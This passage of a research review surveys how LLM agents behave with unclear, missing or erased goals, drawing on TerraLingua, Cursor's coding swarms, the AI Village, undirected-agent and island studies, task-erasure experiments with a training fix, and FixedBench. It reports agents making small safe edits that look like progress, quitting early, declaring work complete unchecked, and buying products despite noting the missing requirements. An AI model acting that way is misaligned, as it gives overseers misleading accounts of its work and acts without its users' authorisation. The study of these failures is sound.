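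Unlike these cases, *TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, has a comparison group. The researchers placed 20 agents in a simulated world, a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent lived for at most 100 time steps, needed food to survive and could use energy to produce offspring. It could take one action per step, such as writing an artifact, a text that stayed in the world after its author died. All the agents used the same fairly small model, and the researchers ran each condition five times.

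The core condition's prompt gave minimal guidance, the creative condition's prompt encouraged creativity and innovation, and a third condition's prompt stated only the physical rules. In the inert condition, agents received the core guidance and could write artifacts, but nobody could see them afterwards.

| Condition | Artifacts per agent | Average length of a run (time steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 5.31 | 1,671.4 |
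| Creative | 9.62 | 107.8 |
| Physical rules only | 2.33 | 1,589.8 |
| Inert | 3.29 | 2,250.6 |

Encouraging creativity nearly doubled each agent's output, but the population died out. The run lasted 107.8 steps and no agent could live longer than 100, so the group barely outlasted its founders. A Claude model that labelled the agents' behaviour recorded an average of 4.22 instances of artifact creation per agent, 0.25 of foraging and 0.018 of reproduction.

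Although each agent wrote more, the population did not produce more artifacts in total. There were so few births that 9.62 artifacts per agent came to about 190 in a run, while long-lived populations could produce thousands. The texts were not more original either, since the labelling model rated 0.19% of them highly novel, compared with 0.21% in the core condition, but they scored slightly higher on a measure of linguistic complexity.

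The prompt in the creative condition encouraged agents to produce output, so this result is evidence about the downsides of asking for output and only weak evidence about what agents do by default. The condition with only physical rules is more relevant to default behavior, and agents wrote the least in that condition. They should have written more if small models had a strong built-in preference for visible output.

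In the inert condition, however, agents wrote more than three artifacts each although no one could read them. Each artifact took a turn that the agent could have spent finding food. It is unclear whether the agents could tell that their texts had no readers. These populations survived longest, which the researchers attribute to agents having less to process when no documents were visible.

Artifacts had some use when agents could read them. Some marked routes that later agents used to find food, and on average about 41% of a community's agents read a given artifact from that community. Kozobarich draws on the study to argue that documents build shared memory only when someone reuses them, and she found that reuse was missing in the Village.

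### Coding agents that avoided hard tasks

Software projects are a tougher test, because code either runs or fails. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, ran hundreds of agents on single projects for weeks. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. A lock prevented two agents from taking the same task, but agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the speed of two or three. Cursor then replaced the locks with a system that rejected an update if the file had changed since the agent last read it.

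This removed the bottleneck and exposed another problem. No agent took responsibility for the difficult tasks. They made small, safe changes instead, and work continued for long periods without progress. This is the closest match in programming to the Village's spreadsheets, because a stream of small edits looks like steady work. Lin gives no figures for how common it was. The agents' caution may have been sensible for each agent but bad for the project, since a small edit to shared code is less likely to clash with another agent's work.

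Cursor responded by dividing the work between planner agents, which explored the code and created tasks, and worker agents, which each completed one task and ignored the rest. At the end of every cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Lin writes that this solved most of the coordination problems. The judge provided a stopping signal, which the Village's goals often lacked. However, Cursor made several changes at once, so the improvement could equally have come from assigning the hard tasks to specific agents.

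With the new arrangement, agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week. The line count is itself visible output and doesn't show that the browser is good. It is better evidence that a long-running agent made video rendering in a Cursor product 25 times faster, in code that the company accepted for release. Lin credits many of the improvements to removing complexity. For example, Cursor dropped an integrator role it had created for quality control after finding that the role caused more bottlenecks than it solved.

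### Agents that stopped too early

Some agents stop while they have time left, which should be rare if agents simply preferred to produce things. During a run of short sessions with technical faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised that this time it would make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. The organisers eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents, and Kozobarich reports that only repeated reminders brought Sonnet back to work. She also saw agents declare a task complete without checking whether the result was good, and others stop for the day because one agent had announced that it was stopping. At Cursor, Lin found that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts, while some agents occasionally ran for far too long.

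Kozobarich's explanation covers both errors. Agents without reliable evidence that they have reached a goal invent a substitute for it, which can lead them to stop too soon as easily as too late. An explanation that fits opposite results is hard to refute unless it makes a further prediction, in this case that a clear finish should reduce both errors. The Village offers some support for that prediction. When each agent's goal was to build a personal website, which is either online or not, five agents managed it on their own within the week. But o3's search for a spreadsheet during the games week shows that a clear goal did not always help.

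The automatic reminders make any later evidence from the Village harder to interpret, because they prompt agents to continue and can make any agent look busier. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "the hardest skill for an agent is stopping" and attributed this to an architecture that rewards activity. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but the Village's loop does keep prompting agents for another action until the day ends.

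Newer models have become better at staying on task. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 did not abandon goals for spreadsheets as o3 had. Her observation covers a few weeks at most, because GPT-5.2's predecessor, GPT-5.1, joined the Village only in November 2025. Lin's experience supports it, since he found GPT-5.2 much better at keeping its focus and avoiding drift in a quite different harness. But GPT-5.2 could stay on task without serving the task's purpose, as when it sent a thank-you email marked "no reply needed" during the kindness week. Tekofsky also notes that the late-2025 agents often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks.

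When Kozobarich wrote in 2026, the Village had grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. The Doctors Without Borders campaign suggests that the agents still favored procedure after the spreadsheets were gone. The newest models she names are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so we can't tell from her account whether the stronger models of late 2026 behave the same way.

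## Agents given no task at all

The AI Village agents always had a goal, even if it was only to choose one. Giving agents no task tests more directly what they do by default. If they resort to visible output whenever they lack direction, they should produce a lot of it when given no task. Several research groups have tried this since 2025. Depending on the model and the set-up, their agents designed software, philosophised, built towers, or read the same files until time ran out.

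### Eighteen runs with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. In each cycle, the agent could use its tools and then wrote a closing note, from which the harness immediately started the next cycle. The agent could save and search entries in a memory store and send messages to a human operator, who gave minimal replies, but it could not run code. The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want."

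Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project and worked through it. In four, it studied its own thinking by forming hypotheses and testing them. In the other seven, it philosophised about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Studied own thinking | Philosophised | Messages to operator per run | Characters saved to memory per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
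| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 22,800 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 19,300 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2,300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 | 11,600 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 | 13,600 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 | 22,000 |

All six runs with OpenAI's models, GPT-5 and o3, produced projects. Seven of the 18 runs were labeled as projects, and if those labels had been assigned at random, all six OpenAI runs would have received one about once in 2,650 times. In the Village, the same two models neglected their goals to work on spreadsheets. Szeider's agents had no shared chat and no notes from earlier goals, which makes it more likely that the habit comes from the models themselves.

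Three matching runs are weaker evidence than they look. Szeider set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, close to zero, so repeated runs of one model should be similar. However, Grok 4 ran at a temperature of exactly zero and still showed all three patterns.

The two OpenAI models also wrote to the operator less often than the Claude and Gemini models did, and o3 averaged less than one message per run. Messaging the operator was the only way for agents to get outside information. One Gemini agent asked the operator about its purpose, and the operator confirmed that the agent had to generate its own goals.

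Opus 4.1 saved almost as much text about its own nature as GPT-5 saved about its projects, and an observer could count either. The table therefore doesn't separate seven runs that produced output from eleven that did something else. The tools could only produce text, so an agent that preferred making products and an agent that preferred thinking would both have left a lot of writing.

### An algorithm that never ran

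Szeider describes one of the o3 runs cycle by cycle:

- **Cycles 1 and 2.** The agent set itself the objective to "build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", which echoes the prompt's description of it as "designed for continuous exploration". It chose ant colonies as its subject and outlined how ants find routes by leaving scent trails, or pheromones, which programmers have imitated in route-finding algorithms.
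- **Cycles 3 to 5.** It proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes and wrote detailed pseudocode for the new algorithm.
- **Cycles 6 and 7.** It analysed a toy network with only two connections, derived the conditions under which the algorithm would settle down, and related the idea to a technique for training software by reward.
- **Cycles 8 and 9.** It planned an experiment in a simulated grid and wrote a Python script for it, which it had no means of running.
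- **Cycle 10.** It traced the script in its head, predicted that the new method would lead to far fewer failures, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

The work was coherent, with each step building on the last, but nothing outside the model tested the idea. The agent had no literature to search, so it couldn't find out whether negative pheromones were new, and its "result" was a prediction about a program that contained at least four errors. Looking for bugs was a limited form of information gathering.

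One of the Gemini runs, which Szeider classed as self-study, came closer to a real experiment because the agent got an answer that it had not written itself, although the question was trivial. The agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. The prediction failed because the agent read its own notes first, and it then changed the design of its next test.

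Neither run is a case of activity substitution, because there was no goal for the activity to replace. Experiments without a task can show what an agent is inclined to do, but not whether it would neglect an assigned task to do it.

### Agents that read and did not write

Szeider's prompt pushed agents towards action by telling them that they "must proactively choose what to explore", and no agent could end its run early. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) used much shorter instructions, such as "Do what you want" and "You have no assigned task", and gave the agents an action for ending the run. Their ten models, most of them small or fairly old, each received a folder based on public-service work, for example a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing plan. The folders contained matters that an attentive employee could have dealt with, such as pending reviews and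 gaps in the records. Each run lasted up to 50 turns.

In these open-ended runs, 96.9% of agents read the records, but only 18.7% produced a file or set themselves a task. Four in five wrote nothing and continued until they reached the limit. When agents were told to write a short summary of the files, 86.0% produced something, but only half read the records they were supposed to summarise. Agents produced output mostly when they had a task, the opposite of what the output hypothesis predicts.

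The reading was not very productive either. Across all runs, including those with the summary task, agents reread files in 27.3% of turns and read the main records for the first time in 7.9%.

Some of this inactivity may have been good judgement. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but the harness provided no way to request one. Kozachek and Srivastava acknowledge that they had to record such runs as inaction.

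Without a task, Google's Gemma 3 12B never produced anything, while the Swiss model Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 32.2%. Apertus wrote only boilerplate in more than half of its runs, such as generic template text with no facts from the records, which makes it the clearest example in this experiment of output for its own sake. When Claude produced something, it typically read each file once, wrote one summary and stopped.

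Stronger models may act more. A further test used the instruction "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Most models behaved as they had before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had replaced Sonnet 4, worked on at least one open matter in 87% of runs and wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35%. The low overall figure for production is therefore a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

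Long-running agents have also shown little initiative when they had others to talk to. *OpenLife* (2026) followed a group of agents that talked to people and to each other on the chat service Discord. At first the agents did almost nothing except react, and the amount of activity they started themselves stayed low. However, the harness initially contained instructions against acting autonomously, which partly explains the early figures.

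### Calculators, to-do lists and the Game of Life

Another approach is to make the agent set its own tasks. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) instructed an agent built on the small model Qwen3-4B to propose a task whenever the user gave none, solve it, and store a record for the next run. These instructions guarantee output, so the agent's choice of tasks is more informative than the fact that it produced something. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs for recognising special kinds of numbers. The researchers note that such exercises are common in training data. They are also easy to finish, and none required the agent to know anything about its surroundings.

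Nachkov and colleagues report that the agent did not look through the files around it unless the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones. It also repeated tasks when it had not recorded that they were done. Storing the task, the action and the outcome together gave the most varied results. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent adjusted its next task, but it did not save the request and soon lost it. They give no counts, so it is unclear how often any of this happened.

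*Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (Ou, 2026) describes an informal experiment that gave agents a clean computer and let them choose what to do for 42 rounds. Across several restarts from scratch, Claude always built the Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns grow and die on a grid, and Codex always built a to-do app. Both kept adding to their programs until the code was too tangled to maintain.

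Ou warns that giving an agent a computer with a terminal already suggests that it should write code. A comparison of the experiments supports this. Claude models philosophised when they had a memory store, read and summarised when they had a folder of records, and programmed when they had a terminal. The model versions and prompts also differed, but the tools probably determine much of what an undirected agent does.

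### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) at MIT studied agents that could do more than write. They placed 13 copies of an agent called Eko on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The island had platforms of various heights, the tallest called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received text descriptions of the island and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The opening message they received was only "Begin".

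The agents built towers, climbed, laid out pictures on the ground and staged versions of bowling and basketball. Eight of the 13 reached the top of the Spire. Agent 12 never got onto a raised platform and spent most of its time arranging cubes into figures such as a butterfly and a sailboat.

Some of the activity was experimental. Agent 9 noticed that a block thrown in mid-jump went unusually high, and proposed that the block inherited the thrower's speed. If so, a throw made while falling should not go as high as one from the ground. Agent 9 tested this prediction, and it held. The team had not known that their simulator allowed agents to throw blocks higher by jumping.

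Every hour the harness restored the island and cleared the agent's context, so no tower lasted. Only the agent's files survived, including two for memory. One was a log of events, which the agent could add to but not rewrite. The other held techniques and beliefs, which the agent was supposed to correct as it learned. Each session began with all of the second file and one-line summaries from the first.

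A file in the workspace described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, which comes close to an instruction. In five further runs, the team removed this description and shortened the system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. The description was probably not necessary for this activity, although a modest effect might not show up in five runs.

The restarts are a more serious problem. Whenever an agent ended its turn, the harness replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Agents sometimes answered repeatedly with a single full stop, which the researchers labelled resting. The team introduced the hourly resets because agents otherwise became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. The runs without the curious character kept both the automatic replies and the resets, so nobody has measured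 how long Eko would stay active if it were free to stop.

The agents' activities also varied by model. Five agents running GPT-5.5 in Codex and five running Kimi K2.6 took up a much narrower range of activities than the Claude agents, even when given the description of a curious character. The Codex agents also spent more of their time resting or editing their own workspace files than the Claude agents did. OpenAI's models had produced output most reliably in Szeider's experiment, but GPT-5.5 is a later model in a different harness, and either change could explain the contrast.

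### Whether undirected activity counts as exploration

Eko had no goal to be uncertain about, but its world was unfamiliar, and what it learned there might be useful once somebody set a goal. Cloos and colleagues tested this by comparing the 13 experienced agents with 13 new copies that ran the same model but had only instructions in their memory files. Each agent had one hour per goal on a fresh island.

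| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

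Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers. To build a third, an agent must know that the rock produces new cubes when it lands hard enough, which almost all the experienced agents had discovered. With groups this small, chance would produce a gap as large as 8 against 2 about 4% of the time, so the tower result by itself is only moderately strong evidence.

Better evidence comes from editing the agents' memories. When the researchers deleted every mention of the rock technique from Agent 2's files, its typical count fell from six towers to two, but its results on the other goals did not change. When they deleted the mid-jump throw from Agent 1's files, the time it took to get a block onto the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. The agents had evidently gathered usable information, although nobody had told them what it would be for.

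They had also recorded errors. Experience did not help agents build taller towers, perhaps because an hour is long enough to learn stacking, and two experienced agents stacked only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer. Agent 7 had noted that it should throw blocks to stack them because placing them was unreliable. It built taller towers after the researchers removed this belief. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised itself not to waste time on it. As with the Village's summarised notes, agents kept believing what they had written down even when there was reason to doubt it, and here the notes also discouraged them from running the one test that would have exposed the mistake.

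The comparison shows that 30 hours of free activity is better than none, but it doesn't show that free activity is an efficient way to learn, because no group was instructed to explore or practise for the same 30 hours. After finding the rock and throwing techniques, Agent 9 spent roughly the second half of its run laying patterns on the ground with the same few objects, so its run included some exploration but probably a good deal of other activity.

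One way to separate the two is to count what an agent finds out. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, listed the discoverable facts in three kinds of text-based world, such as the locations and important objects in a simulated house. They gave agents up to 100 steps to explore without a task and calculated coverage:

coverage = facts discovered ÷ facts on the list

They then passed each agent's findings to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how much its success rate on real tasks changed.

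| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in later success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |

The prompt asked the agents to gather as much useful information as they could, so the experiment measures how well they explore when asked and gives little evidence of whether they would choose to. The results also show that steps taken without a task vary greatly in value. The small models often repeated themselves or stopped early, and the later agent did slightly worse with their findings than if it had started work at once.

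## Agents that kept acting after the task text was erased

Agents that never had a task may behave differently from agents that lose one halfway through. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* tests the second case by replacing the descriptions of partly finished tasks with "xxxx" while leaving the agent's earlier actions and latest observation in view. The agent could respond with one action or one question.

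### Four hundred unfinished tasks

The unfinished tasks came from three text environments. ALFWorld is a simulated household where an agent moves around, opens things, and heats, cools or cleans objects. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives the example of putting a pillow in an armchair. In *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), agents carry out elementary-school science experiments in a text world, such as growing a plant or mixing chemicals. *WebShop* (2022) introduced a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that matches a written request.

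In one WebShop state, the agent has just selected grey on a page selling curtains. It can now change the colour or click "buy now", but with the request erased, it can't check whether the customer wanted grey. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the prompt did not state the goal. It then reasoned from the earlier click, "assuming 'grey' was the intended constraint (otherwise why click it?)", and bought the curtains.

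The researchers used 150 states each from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and 100 from WebShop, and collected ten responses to each state from five models. The table gives the percentage of responses in which each model acted or asked about the task. A small share of responses fitted neither category.

| Model | ALFWorld: acted | ALFWorld: asked | ScienceWorld: acted | ScienceWorld: asked | WebShop: acted | WebShop: asked |
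|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3 | 18.7 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 94.6 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 22.5 | 41.9 | 56.7 | 96.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 10.7 | 92.3 | 6.1 | 92.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 8.1 | 91.8 | 6.1 | 99.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 1.1 | 91.6 | 3.5 | 92.1 | 0.0 |

Overall, the models acted in 83% of responses. The main exception was ScienceWorld, where GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek asked more often than they acted. ScienceWorld has a built-in command that requests the current task, which the researchers counted as asking. About 93% of the requests there used this command. The two models may have asked more because ScienceWorld offers asking as an ordinary action, though the Qwen models had the same command and seldom used it.

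The instructions may have contributed to the high rates of acting in WebShop. They limited the number of steps and included guidelines on making progress instead of browsing further, and the researchers left them in place when they erased the task.

An earlier version of the experiment shortened the ALFWorld and ScienceWorld descriptions instead of erasing them, so that "cool the bread and put it on the countertop" became "cool bread countertop". GPT-5.4 asked a question in about 7% of cases. Most people would probably guess the meaning too, so this is weak evidence of a fault. In WebShop, however, the altered requests were contradictory, such as specifying both a loose fit and a slim fit, and GPT-5.4 still asked a question only 7.1% of the time.

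### Suggested steps and open choices

The researchers also sorted the states by whether the visible record suggested a next step. In some states, a completed operation pointed to a specific follow-up. In others, the agent still had to choose an object, a destination, a product option or a procedure. They left unclear cases out of the comparison.

In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the record suggested a next step and in 28.9% when a choice was open. Nearly all its other responses were questions. Its overall action rate of 81.3% therefore depends heavily on how many of the sampled states left a choice open.

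A general preference for acting should have produced high rates in both groups. GPT-5.6-Sol mostly continued sequences already under way, which is different from preferring visible output. As in the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agents had no emails or reports to write instead.

Continuing can also be sensible. Half-finished work is evidence about the goal, and a wrong step in a kitchen is usually easy to undo, so asking a question may not be worthwhile. The sorting rules pick out steps that the record suggests, but they do not measure how often those steps suited the erased task.

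This defence is weaker when an agent buys something after acknowledging that it lacks the customer's requirements. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response acknowledged that the task requirements were missing. DeepSeek did so in 920 of its 960 WebShop actions, and GPT-5.4 judged that all 920 depended on details of the missing goal. Coding agents behave similarly when they acknowledge that a bug is already fixed but still edit the code. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the missing task in 92.6% of its ALFWorld actions, but only about half of those depended on the goal, so many of its actions may have been reasonable.

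GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged the problem in fewer than 3% of its actions in every environment. However, it returned a median of 106 characters of analysis, compared with 3,056 for DeepSeek, so it may have recognised the problem without writing it down.

### What changed during fine-tuning

The behaviour of finished models doesn't show where the habit came from, so the researchers fine-tuned seven open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on demonstrations. Each example paired what an agent saw at one step with the response it should give. They tested the models repeatedly over 800 training updates.

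The researchers first measured attention weights, which set how much each earlier word contributes at a given point in a language model's calculation of the next word. They used the same 500 prompts and responses per environment at every test, so any change came from the model and not from the text. During training, attention to the task words fell and attention to the current observation rose. In the median combination of model and environment, attention to the task fell in 84.4% of the model's layers.

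Attention is weak evidence of what a model uses, though. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) compared attention with the effect of removing parts of the text. Attention averaged over the whole model, as in this section's experiment, was a good guide to that effect for some models and a poor one for others. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026), increasing small models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% mostly made no difference to their predictions.

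A second test measured behaviour directly:

1. The researchers took a recorded state and the action that suited its task.
2. They replaced the task with a similar one for which that action was wrong, and changed nothing else.
3. They sampled five responses and counted how many repeated the recorded action.

They did this for 458 pairs of tasks. In one run, they trained Qwen3-8B on all three environments together for 2,400 updates. The share of responses that repeated the unsuitable action rose from 0.6% to 7.2% in ALFWorld, from 0.6% to 5.9% in ScienceWorld and from 7.4% to 11.4% in WebShop.

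Most responses therefore changed when the task changed, although not necessarily to a correct action. In ALFWorld, only 13.3% of the trained model's responses matched a next action that the researchers had verified for the new task. That figure probably understates how often the model chose a correct action, since other actions could also have been right.

One possible explanation is that the models lose track of the task by the time they choose an action. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations in which GPT-5.4 restated the task before every action. Repeats of the unsuitable action still became more common. In one case, the trained model wrote that it had to put two cellphones in a safe, but then moved one to a drawer.

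Ignorance of the world doesn't explain this behavior well either. In an earlier experiment, a model trained on heating tasks sometimes went to the microwave when told to cool something. The same model answered correctly when asked directly whether a microwave should be used for cooling.

### Why imitation permits a model to ignore the task

Training on demonstrations rewards a model for predicting the demonstrator's next action, whatever clues it uses to do so. Suppose every demonstration involves taking a loaf of bread, heating or cooling it, and putting it on the countertop. There are six steps:

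1. Go to the bread.
2. Take it.
3. Go to the microwave or the fridge.
4. Heat or cool the bread.
5. Go to the countertop.
6. Put the bread down.

Only the third step requires the model to read the task. By the fourth, the agent is at the right appliance, which reveals what to do next. If half the demonstrations involve heating, a model that ignores the task and guesses at step three will correctly predict an average of 5.5 of the 6 actions, or 92%, but complete only half the tasks. If all the demonstrations involve heating, a model that always goes to the microwave will predict every action correctly, so training can't distinguish it from one that understands "heat".

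*LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) trained a robot-control model with the written instructions hidden. Averaged over 24 tabletop tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that received the instructions. But when the same arrangement of objects could call for several different tasks, the success rate was 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them.

Lian and colleagues express the problem as an inequality from information theory:

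I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

Once the scene is known, the left side is how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction remains. If each scene in the training data goes with only one instruction, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too, and the instruction adds nothing that helps the model predict the action. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) adds that when the scene almost determines the instruction, a model that ignores language can fit the data nearly as well as one that uses it, and has a simpler rule to learn.

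An agent's own history can mislead it in the same way. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. A model that always repeats the driver's previous action predicts every moment of the demonstration correctly except the one when the light turns green and the driver pulls away. If that model were driving, the car would never move. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to brake only when the brake light on the dashboard is on, although braking turns the light on. Qwen3.5-Plus made a similar mistake with the curtains when it took an earlier click as evidence of what the customer wanted.

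*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* also offers a simple model of why the task might lose influence during training:

prediction at step *t* = *w*ₛ*x*ₛ + *w*ₔ*x*ₜ + *b*

Here *x*ₛ represents the task, which stays the same throughout an episode, and *x*ₜ represents the current situation. Training changes the task weight *w*ₛ in proportion to the average error over the episode, and the situation weight *w*ₔ in proportion to the average of the error times *x*ₜ. If the errors at two steps are +1 and −1, their average is zero, so the task weight stops changing. But if *x*ₜ is 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, the average of the error times *x*ₜ is 0.5, so the situation weight keeps changing.

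The formula is only an illustration, because in it the task shifts every prediction by the same amount, whereas a real task changes which action is right in a given situation. The researchers say they can't fully explain why training shifts reliance from the task to observations.

Imitation also can't be the whole explanation. Reinforcement learning on scored tasks gave Qwen3-4B no demonstrations to copy, yet its repeats of the unsuitable action rose from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop, so rewards for outcomes can have a similar effect. Qwen3-8B acted in 98.5% of the ALFWorld tasks whose text had been erased, even without this extra training. The fine-tuning runs show that a model can become less sensitive to its task, but they don't show how GPT-5.6-Sol or any other finished model came to behave as it does.

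### A penalty for ignoring the task

Researchers have proposed several remedies for misleading clues in imitation learning, but *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that none of the specialised ones has been shown to work on a different instance of the problem. The remedy in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* is Task-Perturbed NLL Optimization (TPNLL). NLL is negative log-likelihood, which is lower the more probability a model assigns to a response.

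For each demonstration, TPNLL calculates the NLL of the recorded response twice, once with the original task and once with a similarly worded but different task. The response should be less probable under the wrong task. The method compares the two values as a ratio:

ratio = NLL with the replacement task ÷ NLL with the original task

penalty = max(0, log(ratio before training) − log(current ratio))

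total loss = imitation loss + 0.3 × penalty

Suppose the two values are 1.0 and 0.5 before training, a ratio of 2. Later they fall to 0.15 and 0.10, so the response is now probable under both tasks and the ratio is 1.5. The penalty is log(2/1.5), or about 0.29, which adds about 0.09 to the loss. There is no penalty when the ratio is 2 or above, so beyond that point, making the response less probable under the wrong task doesn't lower the loss.

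The reinforcement-learning version instead takes some of the responses that scored worse than average, pairs them with a replacement task, and trains the model to make them less probable given that task too.

The researchers tested the models on task types or product categories that were missing from the training data. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with ordinary training and with TPNLL, averaged over three training runs.

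| Model and training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, demonstrations | 54.9 → 59.4 | 25.4 → 32.3 | 47.3 → 51.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, demonstrations | 57.9 → 65.1 | 32.4 → 37.0 | 50.9 → 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, demonstrations | 26.4 → 29.9 | 30.2 → 33.2 | 53.9 → 57.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 46.7 → 59.4 | 22.3 → 26.7 | 70.4 → 74.5 |

Some individual gains are uncertain. Qwen3-8B gained 4.5 points in ALFWorld, but results with ordinary training varied by about as much between runs. But TPNLL did better in all twelve comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The choice of replacement task also matters. When the researchers picked replacements at random, Qwen3-8B did about as well as with ordinary training, perhaps because the recorded response was already improbable under an unrelated task.

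TPNLL offsets only part of the harm from reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B repeated the unsuitable action in 1.4% of ALFWorld responses before training, 12.6% after training without the penalty, and 8.6% after training with it. The loss also does not reward asking questions, so a model could learn to distinguish heating from cooling and still act when the task text is "xxxx".

### Information that does not affect the action

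The model that mentioned the safe but used the drawer had the information it needed, at least in its own text. Okcu and colleagues studied this kind of failure in their text maze, where gpt-oss-20b sometimes walked into walls that it could correctly report. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, the classifiers correctly identified in every test case whether it held the key and whether the door was open. After it reasoned, their accuracy was about 89%. They identified the model's exact position much less often, in 34.8% of cases before reasoning and 13.1% after.

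The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. If better information about the maze had driven these changes, the model's reports about its surroundings should have changed too. But across 682 changes of preferred move, a report became correct or incorrect only 14 times. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one, all six reports stayed correct. The researchers obtained the reports by questioning the model separately, so it may have worked out some of the answers only when asked.

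Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. The researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model always switched to that move when it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%. Even when that probability was at least 95%, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. The influence of recent text might also help explain why agents continue a recorded sequence of actions after losing the task, although a list of past actions is a much weaker prompt than a sentence naming the next one.

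*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports a related gap between a model's reasoning and its actions, in a task that depends more directly on gathering information. The small model Gemma 2 27B had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. A good method is to give a bonus to options that have been tried less often, because their payoffs are more uncertain. The model worked through this method correctly in 87% of cases. In those cases, it still chose the action the method recommended only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the options it had already tried. Reinforcement learning on their own reasoning improved the choices of two smaller Gemma models, so training can also make a model more likely to act on what it has worked out.

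## Coding agents asked to fix bugs that were already fixed

An agent with a clear task can still have nothing useful to do if somebody has already done the work. This often happens in software projects, where bug reports stay open after a programmer has fixed the bug. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar tested this situation with FixedBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the correct result is no change to the code. The five models they tested edited the code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases.

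### How FixedBench works

The tasks are a random sample from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. Each task includes a bug report, the code before the fix, the developers' fix, and tests that fail without the fix and pass with it. An agent normally starts from the broken code. For FixedBench, the researchers applied the developers' fix first and then gave the agent the original bug report. Reviewers had removed vague reports from the set, so the agents had little reason to ask what a report meant.

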